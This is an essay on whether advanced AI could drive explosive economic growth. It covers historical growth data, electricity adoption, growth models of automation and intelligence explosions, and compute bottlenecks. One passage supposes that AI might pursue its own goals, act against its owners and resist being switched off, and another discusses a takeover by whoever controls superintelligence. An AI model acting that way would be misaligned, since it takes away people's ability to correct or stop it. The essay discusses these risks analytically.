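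Estimates of ancient output involve even more guesswork. Roodman assumed an income of $400 per head in 10,000 BC, roughly what people need to survive, and filled in most of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose with population. To check whether errors in the ancient figures would matter, he raised them all, which moved the median date to 2043, and then lowered them all, which moved it to 2050. But this only tests for errors in the same direction. If some figures are too high and others too low, they could make growth appear to accelerate when it didn't, or hide a real acceleration.

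Garfinkel accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution but doubts that this continued an older trend. Using population figures up to 1700, he estimated that *B* was between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes plain exponential growth. He thinks a single transition from farming to industry fits the record at least as well, because so much else changed at the same time, including energy sources, education, finance and organised research.

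In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that growth must have sped up at some point before 1700. If the economy grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BC, it would have grown 13,000-fold before the year 1, which nobody believes. But this argument depends heavily on the estimate for the year 1. If the economy only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise over the earlier period, which is much more plausible. Kremer's population figures rise 42-fold from 10,000 BC to the year 1. Roodman assumes that estimates for the year 1 could be wrong by 75%, so this evidence for early acceleration is weak.

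Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether *B* equals 1, when any value above zero eventually leads to infinity. He agreed that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, but he didn't find this reassuring, since Hanson's episodes imply an even more sudden jump. He also thought Hanson's model had little theory behind it. He argued that, taken literally, the model means the seeds of every economic revolution were already present two million years ago.

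Garfinkel concluded that the two accounts are "at least comparably plausible". His criticism greatly weakens any projection that extends a smooth curve. It has much less effect on the broader claim that growth could speed up again, because a world that has been through one or two transitions could go through another. Christiano's answer to whether history suggests another acceleration soon was "maybe, maybe not", and he thought Garfinkel's evidence did not change it.

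### Why growth stopped accelerating

The best-measured part of the record is a much stronger argument against acceleration. Income per head in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, while electricity, the internal combustion engine and computers transformed the economy. These technologies may have kept growth from falling, but they did not raise it for long. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) likewise treats growth in income per head in the leading economies as constant for 150 years. If AI is a technology like these, the record suggests that it will help sustain growth of about 2%.

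Falling birth rates can explain why the acceleration stopped. In Kremer's fuller model, rising income at first makes population grow faster, because fewer people die. Beyond a certain income, parents choose to have fewer children, and extra output makes people richer but doesn't increase their number. This breaks the feedback loop in which more people develop more technology, which in turn supports more people.

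The mathematics of this explanation is neat. Kremer uses an equation for technology that he takes from the economist Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = *g* *p*<sup>ψ</sup> *A*<sup>φ</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population and *g* is a constant for how productive people are at research. The exponent ψ measures how much more a larger population discovers, and φ measures how much existing technology helps with new discoveries. If φ is below 1, each 1% improvement takes more research than the last. A steady rate of improvement then requires a growing population, and if population grows at rate *n*, technology grows at ψ*n*/(1 − φ).

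Kremer shows that ψ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4 fit both periods. With population growing at 1% a year, technology grows at a constant 1.2 × 1% / 0.6 = 2% a year. But if technology limits population, as Malthus thought, the same values make population's growth rate proportional to its size, so growth is hyperbolic. People could have been equally good at inventing in both periods, but the share of their extra output that went into raising more children changed.

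One weakness of this account is that, as Roodman points out, population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income growth hardly changed. Ideas cross borders, so world population matters more than that of one country, and the share of people doing research has also risen. Even so, it is a little suspicious that these changes balanced to give such a steady rate. Jones has more recently explained the steadiness by weak links in production.

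If AI systems can do the work of human researchers, they could restore the missing link between output and the number of researchers. An economy could then use its output to add researchers by building chips, data centres and power stations, without waiting for the human population to grow. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* notes that models in which ideas get harder to find are consistent with steady growth since 1880, but also allow hyperbolic growth if more output leads to more people. For this purpose, an AI system that can invent things counts as a person.

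The new loop could also be much faster than the old one. A newborn takes more than twenty years to become a researcher, while a company can add computers within months. But people would remain a bottleneck unless AI could do all the essential parts of research. The long record contains no case of machines replacing researchers, so it can't show whether AI will do so. Growth models of AI automation describe the conditions under which automation would lead to explosive growth.

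### Limits to very long growth

Steady growth can't last forever either. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that after 8,200 years of 2% annual growth, the world economy would be about 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

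Karnofsky wrote a follow-up to answer readers who objected that value doesn't have to come from materials, since creative people might keep finding ways to make life better with the same atoms. The objection is reasonable for the next few centuries, when better software, medicine and art could add a lot of value with few extra resources. It is much harder to believe once growth requires each atom to yield more value than the whole world now produces.

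Growth must therefore slow down at some point, perhaps after speeding up first, or end in collapse. This undermines the assumption that 2% growth is the natural state of an economy, because it could last only about 8,200 years, which is short compared with the time humans have existed. But the limit is little help in predicting growth this century. The economy could grow at 2% a year for another thousand years without reaching Karnofsky's limit, and even at 30% a year it would take about 620 years to get there.

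### What two transitions can support

The record contains only two widely accepted accelerations, the arrival of farming and the Industrial Revolution. How soon to expect a third depends on whether one counts in years or in doublings of world output. Two accelerations in roughly 12,000 years is one every 6,000 years, which gives a chance of about 2% in any one century. Hanson counts doublings instead. In his preferred version, output doubled about nine times in the hunting era and about eight times in the farming era, and it has already doubled more than nine times in the industrial era, so by that count the next transition is overdue.

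Christiano also prefers to count in doublings, because he thinks the wait for the next acceleration depends on how fast the economy is already growing. This has some merit, since a modern economy tries out far more new ideas in a century than an ancient one did. But two past accelerations can't settle which way of counting is right, and the choice changes the answer from "very unlikely this century" to "any time now". They are an even worse guide to how fast growth would become.

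A long period of steady growth can end. In Hanson's model, farming economies grew by less than 0.1% a year for thousands of years, and someone who projected that rate forward from 1700 would have been badly wrong. A century and a half of 2% growth is a much shorter run. It is good evidence of what happens while people do the inventing and have fewer children as they get richer, but much weaker evidence of what would happen in an economy that can manufacture its own researchers.

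## What earlier technologies suggest, and where the comparison fails

Electricity did little for American productivity until about forty years after the first power stations opened. In 1899, electric motors provided less than 5% of factory power capacity, and only 3% of homes had electric light, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990). Both shares took roughly another twenty years to reach 50%. This delay is the best-known precedent for expecting AI to change the economy slowly.

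### How factories adapted to electricity

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that owners at first kept much of this equipment and used electric motors to turn the shafts, with one motor for each group of machines. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and shut down one department without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, likewise found that saving energy mattered less than getting more output from the same labour and capital.

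But replacing a steam-era factory that still worked was rarely profitable, so many owners waited to switch until the 1920s, when electricity was cheaper and conditions for investment were good. For about three decades before that, manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries.

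David and Wright credit electricity with only part of the boom. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year were moving to the United States, but the war and then new laws stopped them. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers for longer, which suited factories where one disruption could hold up everything else. The timing of the boom therefore depended partly on immigration law, so the forty-year delay was not inherent to electric motors.

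Slow early gains are also weak evidence that a technology's later effect will be small. Anyone who judged electric motors by the productivity figures of 1910 would have badly underestimated them. But even in the 1920s, electricity's best decade, total factor productivity in the whole private economy rose by only about 22%, or 2% a year. That is less than the 3 to 5% a year that Brynjolfsson and colleagues' definition of transformative AI implies.

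### How long countries take to adopt inventions

Electricity could be an unusual case, so economists have also measured adoption delays across many technologies. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They inferred when each country adopted a technology from the shape of its usage curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. The average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years (45 in the version published in 2010), and the median was 35. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later a technology was invented. This trend began long before computers, but it can't continue indefinitely because lags can't fall below zero.

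In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, with enormous variation.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag, years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
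| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The averages include many poor countries, so they overstate the delay in the countries likely to adopt AI first. Comin and Hobijn estimate that the United States adopted steam and motor ships 25 years after the first American patent, and Nigeria 171 years after it. The short lags for digital technologies can also mislead. The figure for 4G counts people within range of a network, whether or not they use it. The internet arrived quickly, but the average country in Fink and colleagues' sample used it less than half as intensively as advanced economies did.

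A forty-year lag is therefore a poor default assumption for AI. But the figures provide little evidence about the delay that mattered in David's factories, which came from rebuilding the workplace after the technology had arrived.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI. They separate three steps: the invention of new AI methods (such as language models), the development of products that use them (such as AI code editors), and people's adoption of those products. They argue that each step has its own speed limit and that the large economic effects will take decades.

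Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 applications of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most organisations still used statistical techniques that were decades old. Safety is a major reason. A sepsis detection tool made by the health software company Epic seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Use can be limited outside medicine too. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

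"Normal" is a slightly misleading word for this view, because Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal. They dispute that AI's effects will be sudden and that people will lose control of it, but they don't say the total change will be small. They say they don't know what will happen after the next few decades. They point out that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have usefully prepared for an industrial world without being able to predict computers.

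*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI resembles past technologies. This is a fair criticism of the inference. An unprecedented technology could also start slowly, since its first users would still have old equipment and habits.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on how far AI might go. They call it transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think that human and organisational change will limit the pace, but they treat each bottleneck as something people might remove. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for instance, regulators might accept computer simulations for some of the testing. This makes history less useful for predicting a date,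 because the delay depends partly on how willing governments and firms are to change their procedures.

### Where AI may break the pattern

People who expect AI to break with these precedents mostly point to five properties. Companies can copy AI cheaply, deliver it over existing networks, use it to do research, and use it to do the new jobs that automation creates. It might also act against its owners' wishes.

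How easily AI can be copied affects both how fast the transition would happen and how large it would be. Manufacturers had to build every steam engine separately, whereas a trained AI model is a file, and a company that has one skilled AI worker can have a million as soon as it has the computers to run them. The main objection is that the chips, data centres and power stations this requires take time and money to build. Firms have also been copying ordinary software for decades without any lasting rise in growth, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because AI, unlike ordinary software, can take on work that nobody has written a program for.

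Electricity companies had to run wires to every factory, while a new AI model can reach anyone with an internet connection on the day of its release. But faster access may not make firms reorganise any faster, and in David's account reorganisation was the main obstacle. Factories with electric power still needed new buildings, new layouts and differently trained workers, and firms that want more than small savings from AI may have to change just as thoroughly.

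AI's ability to do research matters most for the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, because it could restart the acceleration that ended when birth rates fell. It therefore affects how fast, large and permanent the transition would be. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do research without help. They see rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, but when they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence about the models they tested, and they plan to repeat the test with newer ones. A longer-lasting objection is that much research needs slow physical experiments, however good the researcher is.

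When earlier machines took over tasks, people moved to new ones that machines couldn't do. If AI can learn the new tasks as quickly as people can, people may have no new work to move to, which could make this transition larger and more permanent than earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, but this assumes that people remain better at controlling AI than other AI systems are.

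Economists have a more general reply, based on comparative advantage. Suppose a computer can do $100 of design work or $20 of bookkeeping in an hour. While computers are scarce, their owners will use them for design and pay people to keep the books, even if the computers are better at both tasks. But if anyone can rent another computer for $1 an hour, nobody will pay a person much more than $1 for the same amount of bookkeeping. People would still have work, but it might not pay enough to live on.

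### The comparison with horses

Working horses ended up in this position. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to these horses as a warning.

Railways increased the demand for horses, which moved goods to and from the stations. Trucks and tractors later did the same work as horses. As these machines got cheaper, a horse's work became worth less than its food and stabling on more and more farms, and owners stopped keeping them. Britain's handloom weavers similarly gained from spinning machines before power looms ruined them. So if AI raises wages for a while, that would not show that it always will.

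The weavers' children could find other jobs, unlike horses, because they could offer thinking as well as muscle power. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what people will do once machines replace brain power too. They might do work that customers want a person to do, such as caring for children or performing music. These jobs could pay well if everything else became cheap and people spent the money they saved on them. It is hard to say how many people these jobs could employ, and some customers may stop caring whether a person does the work.

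People also have protections that horses lacked. They own houses, shares and pensions, so many would gain from an economy run by machines even if their wages fell. They can also vote to tax that economy and share the proceeds, and those who own little would depend almost entirely on such political decisions. And the number of people doesn't depend on what employers need, whereas the number of horses fell because owners stopped breeding them. The comparison with horses is therefore reasonable as a warning about wages but much weaker as a prediction about living standards.

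### Bargaining power and control

Workers have political influence partly because employers and governments need them. They can strike, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Labour scarcity can also raise wages sharply, as it did in the American boom of the 1920s, when immigration stopped and employers had to compete for the workers already there. AI would instead add a vast supply of labour that needs no wages. British wages caught up with output after Engels' pause, but employers still needed workers then. If they no longer did, wages might never recover.

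Oil-rich monarchies offer a rough precedent for workers losing economic leverage, because a government funded by oil revenue depends less on its citizens' work or taxes. Norway was a democracy before it found a great deal of oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive this loss if they are strong beforehand.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses a more extreme outcome, in which whoever controls superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) takes power over everyone else. It recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Such a takeover could be a bigger transition than the Industrial Revolution because it could be permanent, even if it hardly changed economic growth. Past rulers depended on people who could desert them,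 but a ruler with AI soldiers and officials might not need such people.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make a monopoly difficult to keep. Wide availability also gives more people dangerous abilities, and they want much more work on helping society withstand misuse. Restricting access to AI makes misuse harder but gives more power to those who still have access.

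Unlike a steam engine, AI might also have goals of its own, act against the wishes of everyone, including its owners, and try to stop people from switching it off. This difference matters mainly for how permanent the transition would be, because people who had lost control to a more capable system might be unable to regain it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of superintelligence as usually described and expect people and organisations to stay in charge of AI as a tool. Businesses have a strong reason to avoid systems they can't control, but they also have a reason to give AI more freedom when it saves them money, so commercial incentives alone don't determine whether people will stay in charge.

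### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. The world's research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that the intellectual work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the work done by humans. If AI matched the research effort of all human researchers and then grew tenfold in a year, the combined effort would rise more than fivefold.

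To show what this would be like, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the Moon less than four years later. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if he and the others had been forced to decide within a day, their course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks".

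Faster technological change is dangerous because people and institutions would stay as slow as before. If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the last hundred years of technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

But slow institutions also limit how much of a century's progress could reach people. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' public notice. If AI discovered a hundred years' worth of drugs in a decade, delays like this might mean that patients received only a fraction of them in that time. Weapons and surveillance could spread faster, since a government in an arms race can skip steps that a drug company can't. This uneven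 acceleration could be more dangerous than the one in the thought experiment, even though less would change overall.

### Measuring "ten times the Industrial Revolution"

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) to be "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", over a decade rather than a century, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. The Press and Journal quotes a looser version, in which AI is "at least as big as the Industrial Revolution, possibly bigger". He repeated the ratio in a July 2026 essay, where he also said nobody knows for sure what will happen, as The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* reports.

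The claim that advanced AI would be "ten times" the Industrial Revolution is vague unless it specifies a measure. Income per head, for example, doubled in Britain between 1760 and 1860 and rose about 33-fold worldwide between 1800 and 2000. "Ten times" could mean ten times the gain or ten times as many doublings. At "ten times the speed", Britain's doubling would take 10 years instead of 100, and the worldwide rise would take 20 years instead of 200.

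| Starting point | Meaning of "ten times" | Required rise | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1760–1860 | Ten times the gain | 11-fold in 10 years | 27% |
| Britain, 1760–1860 | Ten times as many doublings | 1,024-fold in 10 years | 100% |
| World, 1800–2000 | Ten times the gain | 321-fold in 20 years | 33% |
| World, 1800–2000 | Ten times as many doublings | about 10<sup>15</sup>-fold in 20 years | about 470% |

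Even the lowest figure is far above anything in the historical record, and the highest is hard to take seriously. Some other measures, such as life expectancy, don't work at all, because ten times the worldwide gain would be another 360 years.

A measurable version of the forecast would also need a starting date. Steam made its largest contribution to British growth about a century after Watt's patent, so a technology that followed the same path ten times as fast would take about ten years to make its largest contribution. The forecast could be proved wrong much sooner if those ten years began with the first useful language models than if they began with some future system. At 27% growth a year, income per head would double in under three years, and national statistics would show the boom well before the ten years were over.

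## Growth models in which full automation causes an explosion

Growth of 30% a year has no precedent, but fairly ordinary economic models produce it once machines can do all the work. One reason is that machines can then build more machines, so the supply of workers no longer limits growth. The other is that machines can do research, which improves technology, including the machines themselves. Either mechanism could raise growth alone, but together they have a much larger effect.

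### Machines that build machines

A farmer who buys a second tractor gains little, because he can only drive one at a time. If tractors drove themselves, the second would be nearly as useful as the first. In an economy where machines do all the work, doubling the machines doubles output:

*Y* = *AK*

Here *Y* is yearly output, *K* is the capital stock (machines, buildings and equipment) and *A* is output per unit of capital. If people save and invest a share *s* of output, and a share *d* of the capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate *sA* − *d*.

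Suppose people save 25% of output, a year's output is worth a third of the capital stock (*A* = 1/3), and 5% of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 3.3%, slightly below the growth of the world economy between 2000 and 2019. So full automation isn't enough for explosive growth. At the same saving rate, growth of 30% requires an *A* of 1.4, or about four times as much output from each unit of capital.

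| Saving rate | Output per unit of capital (*A*) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 0.33 | 11.7% |
| 25% | 0.67 | 11.7% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 30% |
| 25% | 1.4 | 30% |

With an *A* of 1.4, a machine produces output worth its own cost in under nine months, compared with three years for today's capital. Much of today's capital consists of houses, roads and offices, which produce little each year relative to their cost. Robots and computers that run day and night could produce much more, so an *A* of 1.4 is less far-fetched than it sounds. But today's wages are a poor guide to *A*. A $50,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $70,000 a year seems to have an *A* of 1.4, but the value of its work would fall as robots became plentiful. In the long run, *A* depends on how many machines a machine can build in a year.

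Better technology could raise *A*, and the growth rate would then rise every year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give the example of robots that double in number in the first year and triple in the second. How quickly growth accelerates depends heavily on the speed of research. If *A* starts at a third and rises by 2% a year, it takes about 72 years to reach 1.4, but at 10% a year it takes about 15.

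Trammell and Korinek show that even if people save less as they get richer, saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption. This is because a higher *A* also raises the return on saving. Automation would also shift income from workers to owners of capital, who currently save a larger share of what they earn.

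Machines don't even have to be perfect replacements for people. Capital can drive growth without more workers if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, though most current estimates put it at one or below. Trammell and Korinek add that if machines can do all human work at *any* price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. But if a machine costs ten times as much as the worker it would replace, and wages rise by 2% a year while the machine's cost stays the same, it becomes competitive only after 116 years.

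### Machines that do research

Growth models usually describe research with the equation that Kremer took from Charles Jones. With *T* for the level of technology and *R* for research effort, it is

d*T*/d*t* = *cR*<sup>λ</sup>*T*<sup>φ</sup>

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ, which Kremer wrote as ψ, is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, for example, a hundred times as many researchers make discoveries only ten times as fast. The exponent φ again measures how much existing technology helps with new discoveries, and it is lower if people make the easiest ones first.

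While people do the research, *R* depends on how many of them there are. Once AI does it, better technology can raise *R* directly, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If *R* grows in proportion to *T*, the equation becomes

d*T*/d*t* ∝ *T*<sup>φ + λ</sup>

and technology's growth rate is proportional to *T*<sup>φ + λ − 1</sup>. Progress therefore accelerates if φ + λ is greater than one and slows down if it is less. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If φ + λ is 1.2, each further doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the equation reaches infinity after 7.7 years. If it is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer.

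The two exponents are hard to measure separately, because slow progress could mean either that researchers get in each other's way or that the remaining ideas are harder to find. But φ + λ is greater than one exactly when λ/(1 − φ) is greater than one. This ratio is easier to estimate because, when technology and research effort both grow steadily, it equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

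Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated in 2020 that the ratio for the economy as a whole was about a third. Research effort had to grow three times as fast as technology, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find. Kremer's values imply a ratio of 2, but he compared technology with the whole population, which has grown more slowly than the number of researchers. Another estimate, 0.6, allows for a fall in researchers' average ability as more people entered the profession. That estimate may suit AI better, because a company can run many copies of its best model.

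The ratio is higher in computing, the field that determines how many AI researchers a given budget can buy. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) collects several estimates for software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent ones.

| Field | Estimated ratio λ/(1 − φ) |
|---|---|
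| Whole economy | 0.33 |
| Whole economy, adjusted for researchers' ability | 0.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Three areas of AI research | 1.2–1.9 |
| Semiconductors | about 5 |

Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if the ratio stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed it. But the estimates come from limited data, and the semiconductor figure assumes that chip designers gained nothing from progress in other industries. Forethought also cites a range of 0.5 to 2 for AI software after accounting for limited computing power for experiments. It gives a 50% chance that progress in software alone would accelerate, and the current evidence can hardly support a more confident answer.

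### The two mechanisms together

An intelligence explosion in software wouldn't necessarily cause an explosion in economic growth. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines do all the research but production still needs people. If technology's long-run growth rate is a third of the population growth rate before research is automated, automation raises it only to half. Growth could still boom temporarily, and the boom could be large. They estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

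Automating production as well makes the feedback much stronger, because better technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more machines, which do more research. Let α be the exponent on capital in production, which roughly equals capital's share of income and is now about a third. If machines do all the research, growth is hyperbolic when

λ/(1 − α) > 1 − φ

The economic loop therefore multiplies the research ratio by 1/(1 − α). With α at a third, Bloom's ratio, the most pessimistic in the table, rises from 0.33 to only 0.5, so growth doesn't explode. But if machines took over enough of production to raise α above two thirds, the ratio would exceed one and growth could explode.

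Tom Davidson (2021) and Erdil and Besiroglu make similar arguments for explosive growth, based on increasing returns. Doubling all the workers and machines would double output with the same technology, but the additional researchers would also improve technology, so output would more than double. Unlike the human population, an AI workforce could grow in line with output. Potlogea and Ho write in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that the AI workforce in Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis could grow fast enough to cause explosive growth even without increasing returns.

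Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the argument to many kinds of research that improve one another. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips run more software. Growth becomes explosive if these technological loops and the economic loop are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple case with only software and chips, the two fields can meet this condition together even if neither could alone. Suppose both improve by 1%. The growth rate rises if new improvements in each then arrive 1.1% faster, and falls if they arrive only 0.9% faster.

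In their simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and within six years the economy reaches a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite output. Such a small share can matter because the effects of the feedback loops add together. If software research is already close to accelerating on its own, a small contribution from the rest of the economy is enough. But the simulation does not predict when AI will be able to do all software research, which is the much harder condition to meet.

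Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback in AI research is not yet self-sustaining. They assume that the efficiency of AI methods and the resources spent on improving them both triple each year, so the ratio of the two growth rates is exactly one. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For progress to accelerate without more staff or computing power, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since AI coding agents arrived, but they think it has been rising.

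These studies agree partly because they share some authors. Davidson also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues and works at Forethought, and Korinek co-wrote three of the papers. Most of the models also use the same research equation, so if it does not hold for AI, those models are all wrong in the same way.

### An explosion before full automation

*GATE* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, presents a more detailed model. In it, investors decide how much to spend on computing power. More computing power makes AI better, which lets it take over more tasks. Potlogea and Ho expected explosive growth near full automation and were surprised by how early it began in the model. Growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it reaches 30% a year when AI can do 50% to 70% of them.

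The model allows for bottlenecks by setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks at about 0.6, which makes each task essential. In a more cautious version, developers earn only part of the value they create, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. When AI can do 40% of tasks, the economy in this version still grows 12% a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

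Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's exact numbers. In its standard version, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of gross world product. When they added a 50% chance that AI would never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and let developers earn only part of the value, the implied investment was still 15% of gross world product. Actual investment was far lower, so either investors are missing an enormous opportunity or the model leaves out obstacles they can see.

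Potlogea and Ho say their model leaves out some obstacles to growth, including the slow spread of new technology, the difficulty of building robots and the market power of AI companies. It also leaves out growth in total factor productivity and any software intelligence explosion, both of which would make growth faster. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible, and that it would be a mistake to give it less than a 1% or more than a 99% chance this century. The model supports this modest conclusion better than it supports any particular date for explosive growth.

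### Experiments that researchers can't skip

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait to run experiments.

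How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tests this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of the analysis, computing power and researchers are substitutes, so more research labour can make up for scarce chips. In another, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, both are essential. We can't determine from the data which version is right.

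Chan and colleagues think the second version would probably rule out an explosion driven by software alone. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might improve these methods. Scarce chips are also a much weaker objection to explosive growth in the long run, because a rapidly growing economy could build more of them. The speed of chip production would then determine how fast the economy grew.

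Adding researchers can't speed up some research, because each experiment depends on the result of the last. Trammell and Korinek describe an extreme case in which extra researchers raise the growth rate of technology only up to a fixed ceiling. Bloom's data don't rule this out, since the ratio he estimated could result from two very small numbers or two large ones. The ceiling might be higher for AI, because a company can combine many chips into a single larger system, while human researchers exchange ideas slowly, by talking and writing.

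Incentives could also limit research. A company profits from an invention until someone makes a better one, so if inventions arrived ever faster, those profits would shrink and firms would have less reason to pay for research. Governments could fund research instead. The models with explosive growth mostly leave out this incentive problem. Trammell and Korinek also suggest that research may depend on information from ordinary economic activity. If so, even brilliant virtual researchers would have to wait for factories and hospitals to try their ideas.

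### Equations that reach infinity

The six-year singularity also depends on treating progress as continuous. In practice, AI improves in steps, as people or AI systems use one model to develop the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of a step the generation time and shows that it largely determines whether growth can approach infinity.

If every generation takes the same time, only a finite number fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Ability can then grow faster than any exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time. That can happen only if the generations get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If the first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, they all finish within four years. But if the second takes half as long as the first, the third a third as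 long as the first, the fourth a quarter as long and so on, the total time has no limit.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall to zero. Training a leading model can currently take three months or more, and making a new generation of chips takes years. He expects growth to accelerate while AI shortens these steps, settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

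Even with continuous progress, acceleration need not lead to infinity. The usual research equation links the two only because it raises *T* to a power. Ord's alternative is

d*T*/d*t* = *T* log *T*

in which the growth rate keeps rising but *T* is never infinite. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew. Economists chose the power form largely for convenience, so a predicted infinity may come from the choice of equation.

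This objection is strong against predictions of a singularity but weak against predictions of explosive growth. Suppose each generation doubles AI's ability, and generation time falls to three months but no further. Ability would then grow 16-fold every year without reaching a singularity. The economy could be growing by more than 30% a year long before it mattered whether growth was very fast or infinite.

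The meaning of "ability" in these equations is less clear. In many of the models it means efficiency, or how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power, so Ord says they describe a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency from capability by dividing research into tasks, some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency provides more AI labour for the tasks AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the number of tasks that still need a person. Sustained acceleration requires both, because even a billion copies of a system that can't choose good research questions would still need a person to choose them.

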